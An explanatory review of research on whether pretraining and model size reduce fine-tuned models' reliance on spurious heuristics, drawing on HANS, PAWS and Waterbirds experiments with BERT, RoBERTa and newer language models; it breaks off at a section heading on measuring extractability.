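# Do pretraining and model size reduce reliance on spurious heuristics after fine-tuning?

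## What a spurious heuristic is and how reliance on it is measured

A spurious heuristic is a decision rule that a machine-learning model learns because it fits most of the training data, even though it relies on a property of the input that does not determine the right answer. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites neural networks that read chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and relied on the presence of a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a network does badly on untreated patients, the ones doctors most need it to find.

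The drain is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The collapsed lung is the intended feature. An X-ray of an untreated patient is a counterexample, a training example on which the heuristic gives the wrong label. Some papers call counterexamples "minority examples", and much of the literature calls the heuristic a "shortcut".

Most current models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large, general body of text or images before it sees the task. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that most of the early experiments used, learned from about 16 gigabytes of text by guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task, usually with a new output layer on top of the pretrained network. One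 might expect a model that already knows a lot about language to rely less on crude rules. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models beat models with random starting weights on one test for such rules, and that larger models did better still. On their other test the advantage nearly disappeared, so the measured benefit of pretraining and size depends a good deal on the test.

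The pull towards spurious heuristics comes from the training objective. Fine-tuning ordinarily looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's answer for the input $x_i$ gets further from the label $y_i$. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimization. Every example has the same weight, so a rule that fails on one example in a thousand barely raises the training loss.

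### Natural language inference and HANS

The best-studied spurious heuristics come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. The usual training set is MNLI, which has about 393,000 labeled pairs. In MNLI, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A premise that someone lives in Carrollton is neutral toward the hypothesis that they have a house there, since they may or may not have one.

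Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and had to write, for example, a sentence that it entails. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspect that many workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words. Whatever the reason, shared words and entailment occur together in MNLI far more often than they should. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three rules that a model could learn from this pattern and count the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each one.

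| Heuristic | Rule | A pair on which the rule fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
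| Constituent | A premise entails every complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence overlaps completely with its source, so each rule's counts include those of the narrower rules. The lexical overlap rule is right for 89% of the training pairs it applies to. The 261 pairs where it fails are about one in 1,500 of all training pairs. These failures are weaker evidence against the rule than they might seem, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" / "I care"). A model could handle those by learning a second shallow rule about negation and keep the first. Tu and colleagues later counted 727 counterexamples, which is still fewer than one pair in 500.

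On the ordinary MNLI test set, a model that follows the overlap rule and a model that understands syntax perform similarly. To tell them apart, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, which is a test set on which a known spurious heuristic is bound to fail. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [second noun] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]".

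HANS is also designed to rule out other ways of getting the answer. Its sentences use nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, because a model could label a pair like "The student read the book" / "The book read the student" just by noticing that the second sentence is absurd. Where an example depends on how a particular verb behaves, HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. It merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, because people could reasonably choose either for many HANS pairs.

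After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS pairs whose correct label is entailment, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent. On the non-entailment pairs, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where random guessing would score 50%. It got every subject-object swap wrong, predicting, for example, that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors". It did better on a few constructions, reaching 50% on clauses that follow words like "if" or "unless".

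Three older networks without BERT's pretraining scored between 1% and 11% on the non-entailment pairs. BERT did better than the other three on two of the three heuristics, and McCoy and colleagues noted that they could not rule out pretraining as the reason. Crowdworkers also had difficulty with HANS, averaging 76%, while linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%) pairs, whereas reliance on word overlap would have produced more errors on the non-entailment pairs.

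### PAWS and Waterbirds

Word overlap also misleads models in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A common training set for this task, Quora Question Pairs, contains 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Because the training set has so few pairs with the same words but different meanings, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a challenge set, *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), that includes pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

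Their program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the result only if a language model scored it as fluent. For sentences from Wikipedia, they also translated the text into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases with a different word order. Five people then judged each pair, and the team kept only those on which at least four agreed. The full set has 108,463 pairs.

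A BERT model trained only on Quora pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the Quora part, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, barely below BERT. On HANS, where the two labels are equally common, a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A score in the thirties on PAWS can therefore indicate the same degree of reliance on overlap as a score in the fifties on HANS.

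The spurious correlations in both language tasks arose by accident, but Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) deliberately built one into an image dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious feature of known strength. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Waterbirds has become a standard test for image classifiers.

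Sagawa and colleagues sort the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy on whichever group comes off worst. This is worst-group accuracy. If $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the training data, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\,\text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g.$$

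*ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each training group, and the table below adds two hypothetical classifiers. One uses only the background, while the other has learned something about birds but still relies on the background.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background only | Mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
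| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 95% |
| **Average accuracy** | | | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | | 0% | 60% |

The classifier that has learned nothing about birds averages 95.0%, only two percentage points below the mixed classifier. If the mixed classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 60% to zero, its average would drop by 0.7 percentage points.

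The mixed classifier is close to what happens in practice. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, with ordinary empirical risk minimization. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, yet it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the counterexamples individually, without learning a rule that carried over to new images. Low training loss on the counterexamples is therefore no evidence that a model has dropped the heuristic.

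Worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious feature in advance in order to define the groups. It also depends on a small number of examples, so labelling errors matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. A model that correctly classifies these birds as landbirds is marked wrong.

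### Representing a feature, using it, and switching to it

Lack of relevant knowledge is one of several possible reasons a model fails on a challenge set. Papers often conflate three questions that need separate answers.

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a model represents the intended feature at all. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the model's internal activations, and how easily it can do so is the feature's extractability. Researchers can also test the model on another task that depends on the feature. McCoy and colleagues point out that the BERT model they used does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires at least some information about which noun is the subject. Their fine-tuned version nonetheless scored 0% on subject-object swaps. They thought it unlikely that brief fine-tuning had erased the information about subjects.

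If the spurious and intended features always agree in the training data, a model can fit the data perfectly using either one. Its predictions on test examples where the features disagree then show which one it prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a study of the BERT-like model RoBERTa, centers on the difference between being able to represent a feature and preferring to use it.

One way to measure reliance on a heuristic is to add counterexamples to the training data in increasing numbers and see how many it takes before the model switches away from the heuristic. The switch shows up as a rise in accuracy on the challenge set.

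Min and colleagues named two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pretraining did not teach BERT the necessary syntax. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, it did, but MNLI has too few examples that connect that syntax to the task. Adding about 400 counterexamples changed BERT's behaviour on many constructions, which supports the second hypothesis for subjects and objects. Performance on passive sentences stayed poor, so they leaned towards the first for those. BERT can therefore fail on different HANS templates for different reasons.

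An ordinary HANS score does not give a clear answer to any of the three questions. MNLI contains only a few hundred counterexamples, and the score measures a model's behavior after training on that number. If model A beats model B on HANS, A may prefer syntax without seeing any counterexamples, or it may just need fewer of them than B. The difference matters in practice because, in the second case, A is no safer than B when fine-tuned on a dataset with no counterexamples.

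### What a challenge-set score leaves open

Average accuracy over the two halves of a balanced challenge set reveals little about how much a model relies on a heuristic. A model that always follows the overlap rule scores 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports 62.9% on HANS for ordinary BERT. That average could come from 100% on one half and about 26% on the other, or from about 63% on both.

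*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) measures reliance as accuracy on examples that agree with the heuristic minus accuracy on examples that do not. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the smaller of the two standard BERT models scored 97.3% on the first group and 3.6% on the second after one pass through the training data, a gap of 93.7 points. After six passes it scored 62.0% and 43.5%, a gap of 18.5 points. The average of the two accuracies rose only from about 50% to about 53%, so it hid most of this change. The gap also needs to be read alongside both accuracies, because random guessing has a gap of zero. After six passes, the model's accuracies were not far from random guessing, so it had largely stopped following the overlap rule but had not found a good replacement.

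Higher accuracy on the half where the heuristic fails is also ambiguous, since general skill can produce it. HANS non-entailment pairs contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". A model that learns to handle passives will gain on HANS even if its reliance on word overlap hasn't changed. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested this by scoring the same models on HANS and on MNLI's own high-overlap pairs, where more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% on the non-entailment pairs in HANS and 93.6% on those from MNLI. The smaller BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. The HANS scores suggest that both models depend heavily on overlap, while the MNLI scores suggest that RoBERTa hardly does. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a drop on a challenge set may be partly due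 to the unfamiliar constructions it introduces. That seems right, but the MNLI figure probably understates the models' reliance on overlap, because the negation rule described above can solve a good share of MNLI's high-overlap non-entailment pairs. The true reliance therefore likely lies somewhere between what the two scores suggest.

Joshi and colleagues argue that even an ideal model would not ignore word overlap. They use two quantities from the study of causation. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A film director's name in a review scores low on both, so a good model should ignore it. Overlap in language inference scores high on necessity. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor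 paid the doctor", but the entailment is lost if "teacher" replaces "doctor" in the hypothesis. However, overlap is not sufficient for entailment. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. For a feature like overlap, the sensible test is whether the model treats it as enough on its own, because testing whether the model's answers change at all when overlap changes would penalise correct behaviour.

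Some models that resist a heuristic are simply worse models. According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS is negatively correlated with accuracy on the entailment half across fine-tuned models, for all three heuristics. Models that avoid the constituent heuristic also tend to do poorly on ordinary test data and on most of the other diagnostic sets. The paper conjectures that these models have failed to learn syntax, which would explain the pattern because a model must recognise constituents to be misled by them.

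Finally, reliance on a heuristic can vary widely between training runs of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, but their scores on HANS subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. A difference of ten or twenty points on one kind of HANS sentence is therefore weak evidence about the effect of pretraining or model size unless the comparison includes several runs of each model.

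## How pretrained language models learn from a few counterexamples

Pretrained models beat models without pretraining on HANS mainly because they learn more from the few counterexamples in MNLI, and most of their advantage disappears without those counterexamples. Tu and colleagues showed this by comparing five models. BERT comes in a base size with 110 million parameters and a large size with 340 million. RoBERTa has the same architecture and similar sizes but learned from about 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT. The fifth model was BERT base trained from random weights, without pretraining.

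They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and, separately, on Quora Question Pairs. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version that did best on ordinary held-out examples. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
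| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, the untrained model scored the same as random guessing. Pretraining added about 13 points at base size, tripling BERT's size added another 9, and RoBERTa base beat BERT base by nearly 12 points with almost the same number of parameters. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, also found RoBERTa ahead of BERT, but they point out that this particular RoBERTa may just have turned out better than this particular BERT. With one pretrained copy of each, we can't tell whether RoBERTa's extra pretraining text caused the gain.

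On PAWS, BERT base scored lower than the same model without pretraining, probably because the word-overlap heuristic fails on more than two thirds of the pairs, so a weak model that errs at random gets some of them right by chance.

### Removing the counterexamples

Broad pretraining could explain the gains on HANS in two ways. It might give a model enough general knowledge of language to handle kinds of sentence missing from its fine-tuning data, or it might only help the model learn from the few counterexamples in that data. MNLI contains some, including 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap by Tu and colleagues' count. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found only 241 such pairs, close to McCoy and colleagues' figure. The counts probably differ because each program splits text into words differently.

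To decide between the two accounts, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap, the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and deleted them starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of pairs at random. Random deletion did not change HANS accuracy. Deleting high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model, and once 6.4% of the training data was removed, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest.

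A 6.4% share is about 25,000 pairs, almost one in ten of MNLI's non-entailment pairs and about 35 times the 727 with full overlap. If only full-overlap pairs taught the models to resist the heuristic, accuracy would have stopped falling once those 727 were removed. Instead it kept falling as pairs with partial overlap were removed, so these must count as evidence too. One pair from MNLI's held-out data shows how this could work. In the premise, a man named Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. In the hypothesis, he borrows Whitebelly. Twelve of the thirteen hypothesis words occur in the premise, so the pair doesn't strictly break the rule HANS tests, but it is evidence against the looser rule that more shared words make entailment more likely. A fine-tuned model outputs probabilities and has probably learned something closer to the looser rule.

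Deleting 25,000 high-overlap non-entailment pairs removes evidence for syntax, but it also makes overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data, so the heuristic is more useful during training. Deleting pairs at random doesn't control for this second effect. Still, both effects come from changing the fine-tuning data, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining alone makes a model prefer syntax. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data.

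Their largest model had about 355 million parameters. Zhang and Pavlick ran a harsher test on Llama-2-7B, which is about twenty times that size. They started from copies already fine-tuned on anywhere from none to all of MNLI's training pairs, then fine-tuned them further on up to 73,080 synthetic pairs written by another copy of Llama-2. In one version of this data, every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of the lexical overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero. Because the heuristic was perfect in both directions, this data is more extreme than MNLI with its counterexamples deleted. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a 7-billion-parameter model would do in the milder case, but size and pretraining didn't protect the model when the heuristic fit every pair in the synthetic data.

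Synthetic pairs that Zhang and Pavlick had not selected for bias did much less harm. By their count, 90% of full-overlap pairs in the original MNLI data are entailments, compared with 92% in the synthetic data.

### Why PAWS barely moved

Quora Question Pairs also contains counterexamples, so by this explanation pretraining should have helped on PAWS. Tu and colleagues argue that it didn't because these counterexamples are fewer and harder to learn from. They found 247 pairs with the same words and different meanings among 364,000, or 0.07%.

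To test the second point, they fine-tuned the models on 11,990 PAWS examples, and separately on the same number from HANS. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% even with the whole training set. The Quora data contains 247 counterexamples, about 2% as many as the PAWS training set.

Part of this gap is an artefact of how HANS was built. Its sentences come from a small set of templates, so a model trained on some of them can learn the templates. PAWS starts from real questions and includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. Its sentences average 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and their parse trees are 11.4 levels high against 7.5. Accuracy on PAWS fell as sentences got longer and their trees higher. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore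 depends on what it has to learn from them, and 700 of one kind can help a model more than several thousand of another.

### Longer fine-tuning

BERT base scored 53.8% on HANS in the original paper and 62.5% in Tu and colleagues' experiments. They attribute the difference to the number of epochs. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and Quora examples stopped rising after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept improving until about the tenth.

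The delay comes from non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap, which Tu and colleagues tracked separately from the rest of MNLI. The average training loss dropped fast, but the loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to get near zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off at around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out data.

This is roughly what one would expect when training gives every example equal weight. Early on, the hundreds of thousands of easy pairs dominate the average loss, and the overlap rule correctly classifies most of them. Once the model fits those pairs, they contribute almost nothing to further updates, and the counterexamples account for a growing share of the remaining loss.

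BERT's accuracy on held-out counterexamples rose, so at that stage it had learned at least something that carried over. The image classifier in the Waterbirds experiment, by contrast, memorised its 56 waterbirds on land. Tu and colleagues list as an open question why pretrained models don't overfit to the counterexamples.

Ordinary held-out accuracy looks the same at epoch 5 and at epoch 10. People commonly stop fine-tuning when it levels off, which is before the model has learned from the counterexamples. Bhargava and colleagues also found that better generalization to HANS required longer fine-tuning.

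### Training on related tasks

More data can also come from other tasks. In multi-task training, one pretrained network trains on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. For inference, Tu and colleagues trained BERT base on MNLI together with SNLI (an older inference dataset), the Quora pairs and PAWS. For paraphrase, they trained on the Quora pairs together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

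BERT base's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on subsequence pairs barely changed (52.7% to 53.1%). This is consistent with the model learning from counterexamples, since 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI involve lexical overlap. RoBERTa didn't improve at either size, possibly because it had already learned what it could from MNLI's counterexamples.

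Accuracy on PAWS rose more, from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa base. If the test pairs have the same mix of labels as the Quora part of PAWS as a whole, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 69%. With that mix, a model that gets all the true paraphrases right correctly rejects about 7% of the false ones at 36.1% accuracy and about 21% at 45.9%.

Removing HANS, a challenge set that shows the model directly that overlap can mislead, from the paraphrase training mix lowered PAWS accuracy by only 0.6 points, while removing ordinary MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Tu and colleagues then deleted counterexamples from one dataset at a time. Deleting 228 from the Quora pairs reduced PAWS accuracy by 7.7 points, to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs reduced it by 1.6. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI made no more difference than deleting random pairs.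 So the extra tasks helped the model learn from the counterexamples in the target task but did not replace them, and pretraining plays the same role on MNLI.

### Adding counterexamples

If models rely on heuristics because their training data has too few counterexamples, adding more should help. Min and colleagues wrote a program that takes a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", uses it as a premise, pairs it with a copy that has the subject and object swapped, and labels the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT base for three epochs. The table shows accuracy on different kinds of non-entailment examples in HANS.

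| Kind of sentence in HANS | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| With a relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent pairs | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

The added pairs were not designed to include relative clauses, yet accuracy on relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%. A model that had only learned to recognise swapped sentences would not improve in this way, so it seems to have started using knowledge of sentence structure that it already had. A general hint that word order matters was not enough, because when Min and colleagues instead added pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels, accuracy on the overlap pairs rose from 28% to at most 35%, compared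 with 73% for the swaps.

However, accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on overlap pairs where entailment is the right answer, so part of the improvement comes simply from answering "non-entailment" more often. Overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%.

MNLI already has several hundred counterexamples, yet adding 405 more pairs has a large effect. This is probably because MNLI's own counterexamples teach little about syntax. A model can solve about half of those that McCoy and colleagues counted by noticing a negation, but when a sentence's subject and object are swapped, it has little to go on except who did what to whom.

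The method works because Min and colleagues knew which heuristic they were targeting. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested a more automatic method, in which a language model rewrites MNLI pairs to break up suspected spurious correlations. The rewrites changed the features named in the instructions, but at most 2.1% of the accepted ones were non-entailment pairs with full word overlap, like those in HANS. Such pairs seem to be as rare in a language model's rewrites as in crowdworkers' writing.

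Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for counterexamples already in the training data, without first specifying a heuristic. They trained a simple model whose only input is which words occur in each sentence, and called an example forgettable if the model never learned it, or learned it and later got it wrong. MNLI has 63,390 forgettable examples. Entailment pairs share more words than other pairs across MNLI, but among the forgettable examples they share slightly fewer. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT base was trained for three more epochs on the forgettable examples alone. Its HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and its MNLI accuracy fell by about a point. The same extra training on 63,390 random examples gave a HANS accuracy of 63.6%. On PAWS, training on forgettable examples raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8% for BERT base, and from 48.4% to 65.2% for XLNet large, another pretrained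 model.

Training on forgettable examples from the start worked poorly. BERT reached 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS when trained on its own 17,748 forgettable examples, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% when trained on the same number of random examples. The model apparently needs to learn the task from easy examples before hard ones can correct it.

Ordinary BERT already scored many HANS entailments higher than non-entailments, but it scored both so high that the usual cut-off of 0.5 labelled nearly everything as entailment. After the second round, 0.5 was the best cut-off. Some of what looks like learning syntax may therefore be a correction of the model's over-reliance on overlap, since it already ranked many of the pairs correctly.

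### Remedies that failed

Bhargava and colleagues tried several ways to make BERT-type models generalise from MNLI to HANS. One was a Siamese network, which encodes the premise and hypothesis separately so that the model can't match them word by word. Another was HEX, a debiasing method meant to subtract from BERT's output whatever a simple word-counting model could have produced. Both scored between 51% and 53% on HANS, close to guessing, and HEX also lowered MNLI accuracy to 56%.

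Selecting a better subset of MNLI worked for only one model. RoBERTa large did well on both MNLI and HANS when trained on about a quarter of the data, chosen for difficulty, but adding another 13% of ordinary data eliminated its gain on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues found no such subset for BERT base. They suspect that MNLI contains too little evidence against the heuristic for a selection method to find reliably.

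They also introduced misspellings into the difficult examples, which reduces the word overlap a model can detect. Both BERT and RoBERTa moved towards "entailment" when they were unsure, although less overlap would be expected to produce fewer entailment answers. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. A model may have learned enough syntax to pass HANS and still fall back on "entailment" when the input is unclear.

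Methods that do work can vary widely between runs. *UNMASK* (2026), a system that searches for spurious features in text classifiers, uses the features it finds in a training method called product of experts. A second model that relies on those features makes predictions alongside the main one, so the main model gains little by making the same predictions. This raised BERT base's accuracy on the non-entailment overlap pairs in HANS from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

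### How much depends on the run

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on the same data. On ordinary MNLI pairs, any two of the models agreed on 93.1% of labels. On HANS, the models varied most on the non-entailment half of the lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for the other two heuristics ranged from 1% to 14% and from 3% to 24%.

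Lexical overlap is also the heuristic that most of MNLI's counterexamples contradict. Every run learns a heuristic that has almost no counterexamples, and would presumably drop one that has plenty. When the number is in between, the order of the training examples and the random initialization of the output layer may determine whether a run learns from them in time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that the choice among them is close to arbitrary.

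*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) splits the 100 models into a "generalizing" group, which makes some use of syntax on overlap pairs, and a "heuristic" group, which treats a sentence more like a bag of words. It cites a finding from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, a model in the heuristic basin can't drift into the other one without getting worse at the training task on the way.

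Training software affects HANS scores as much as luck does. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base with a standard library and got 54% on HANS. With their own code, the same architecture averaged 69% over 16 runs. That 15-point gap is as large as the one between BERT base and RoBERTa large in Tu and colleagues' experiments. Comparisons of size or pretraining are therefore not very informative unless one team ran all the models in the same way, and absolute HANS scores from different papers are hardly comparable.

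### Current language models

BERT base is still the usual model for experiments on HANS, and it still fails, scoring 52.4% after ordinary fine-tuning in *UNMASK*. For larger and newer models, more of the evidence comes from prompting, which gives the model a few worked examples along with the question and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave five models eight examples each, from SNLI for the inference test and from the Quora pairs for PAWS. They also tried adding an argument for every possible label to each example.

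| Model | HANS | HANS, with arguments | PAWS | PAWS, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 89% | 65% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 85% | 58% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 81% | 84% | 69% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 75% | 82% | 49% | 42% |

GPT-4o's 88% is well above any score that Tu and colleagues got from fine-tuning, but below the 97% that linguists scored. PAWS remains much harder. Without the arguments, GPT-4o and both Gemini models scored below the 69% that a program would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the best models now can probably do better than the table shows.

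Reasoning before answering helps models a great deal on similar tests. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on plausible and implausible versions of nested sentences like the one in its title. On plausible sentences at the sixth level of complexity, Claude answered 18.0% of the hard questions correctly without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it.

Models can still score well on familiar benchmarks by using cues in the data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from test sentences, which should make most of the questions unanswerable. Models that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool models. Model size made no difference to how much performance remained. Eight language models held up better on newly written items in MNLI's style than on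 new items without its cues, and memory of the test set can't explain that gap. The paper leaves open how much of this reliance on cues comes from word overlap.

Prompting also avoids the harm heuristics cause when a model is trained on data with a skewed correlation. Fine-tuning a large model brings this problem back. Developers often train small "student" models to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, found that the student falls further behind its teacher on unfamiliar data than on data like its training set. They attribute part of this to spurious correlations that the student learns from the training data.

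Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tested a case with no counterexamples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples that fit two rules equally well: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. On new examples where the rules disagree, the model gave the first rule's answer 65.3% of the time and the second's 34.7%. Since the training examples fit both rules equally well, this difference must come from the model or from how the examples are written.

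In another of their experiments, Llama was trained to diagnose patients from written case descriptions, some of which included an early suggestion of what was wrong. The suggestion was right 70% of the time in training, so the share of counterexamples was more than a hundred times that in MNLI. Llama still often followed misleading suggestions. Its accuracy on test cases with a misleading suggestion was 37.0%, against 65.8% on the same cases without one. Some reliance on the suggestions is reasonable, since one that is right 70% of the time deserves some weight when the other evidence is unclear. Adding a one-sentence instruction to each training example to treat suggestions as hypotheses raised accuracy on the misleading cases to 43.7%.

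## Why some features need fewer counterexamples than others

A model needs few counterexamples in its fine-tuning data to drop a spurious heuristic when the intended feature is easy to extract from the pretrained model, and many when the spurious feature is much easier to extract. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* to explain why fine-tuned BERT fails on HANS even though probes recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy.

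### Measuring extractability in bits

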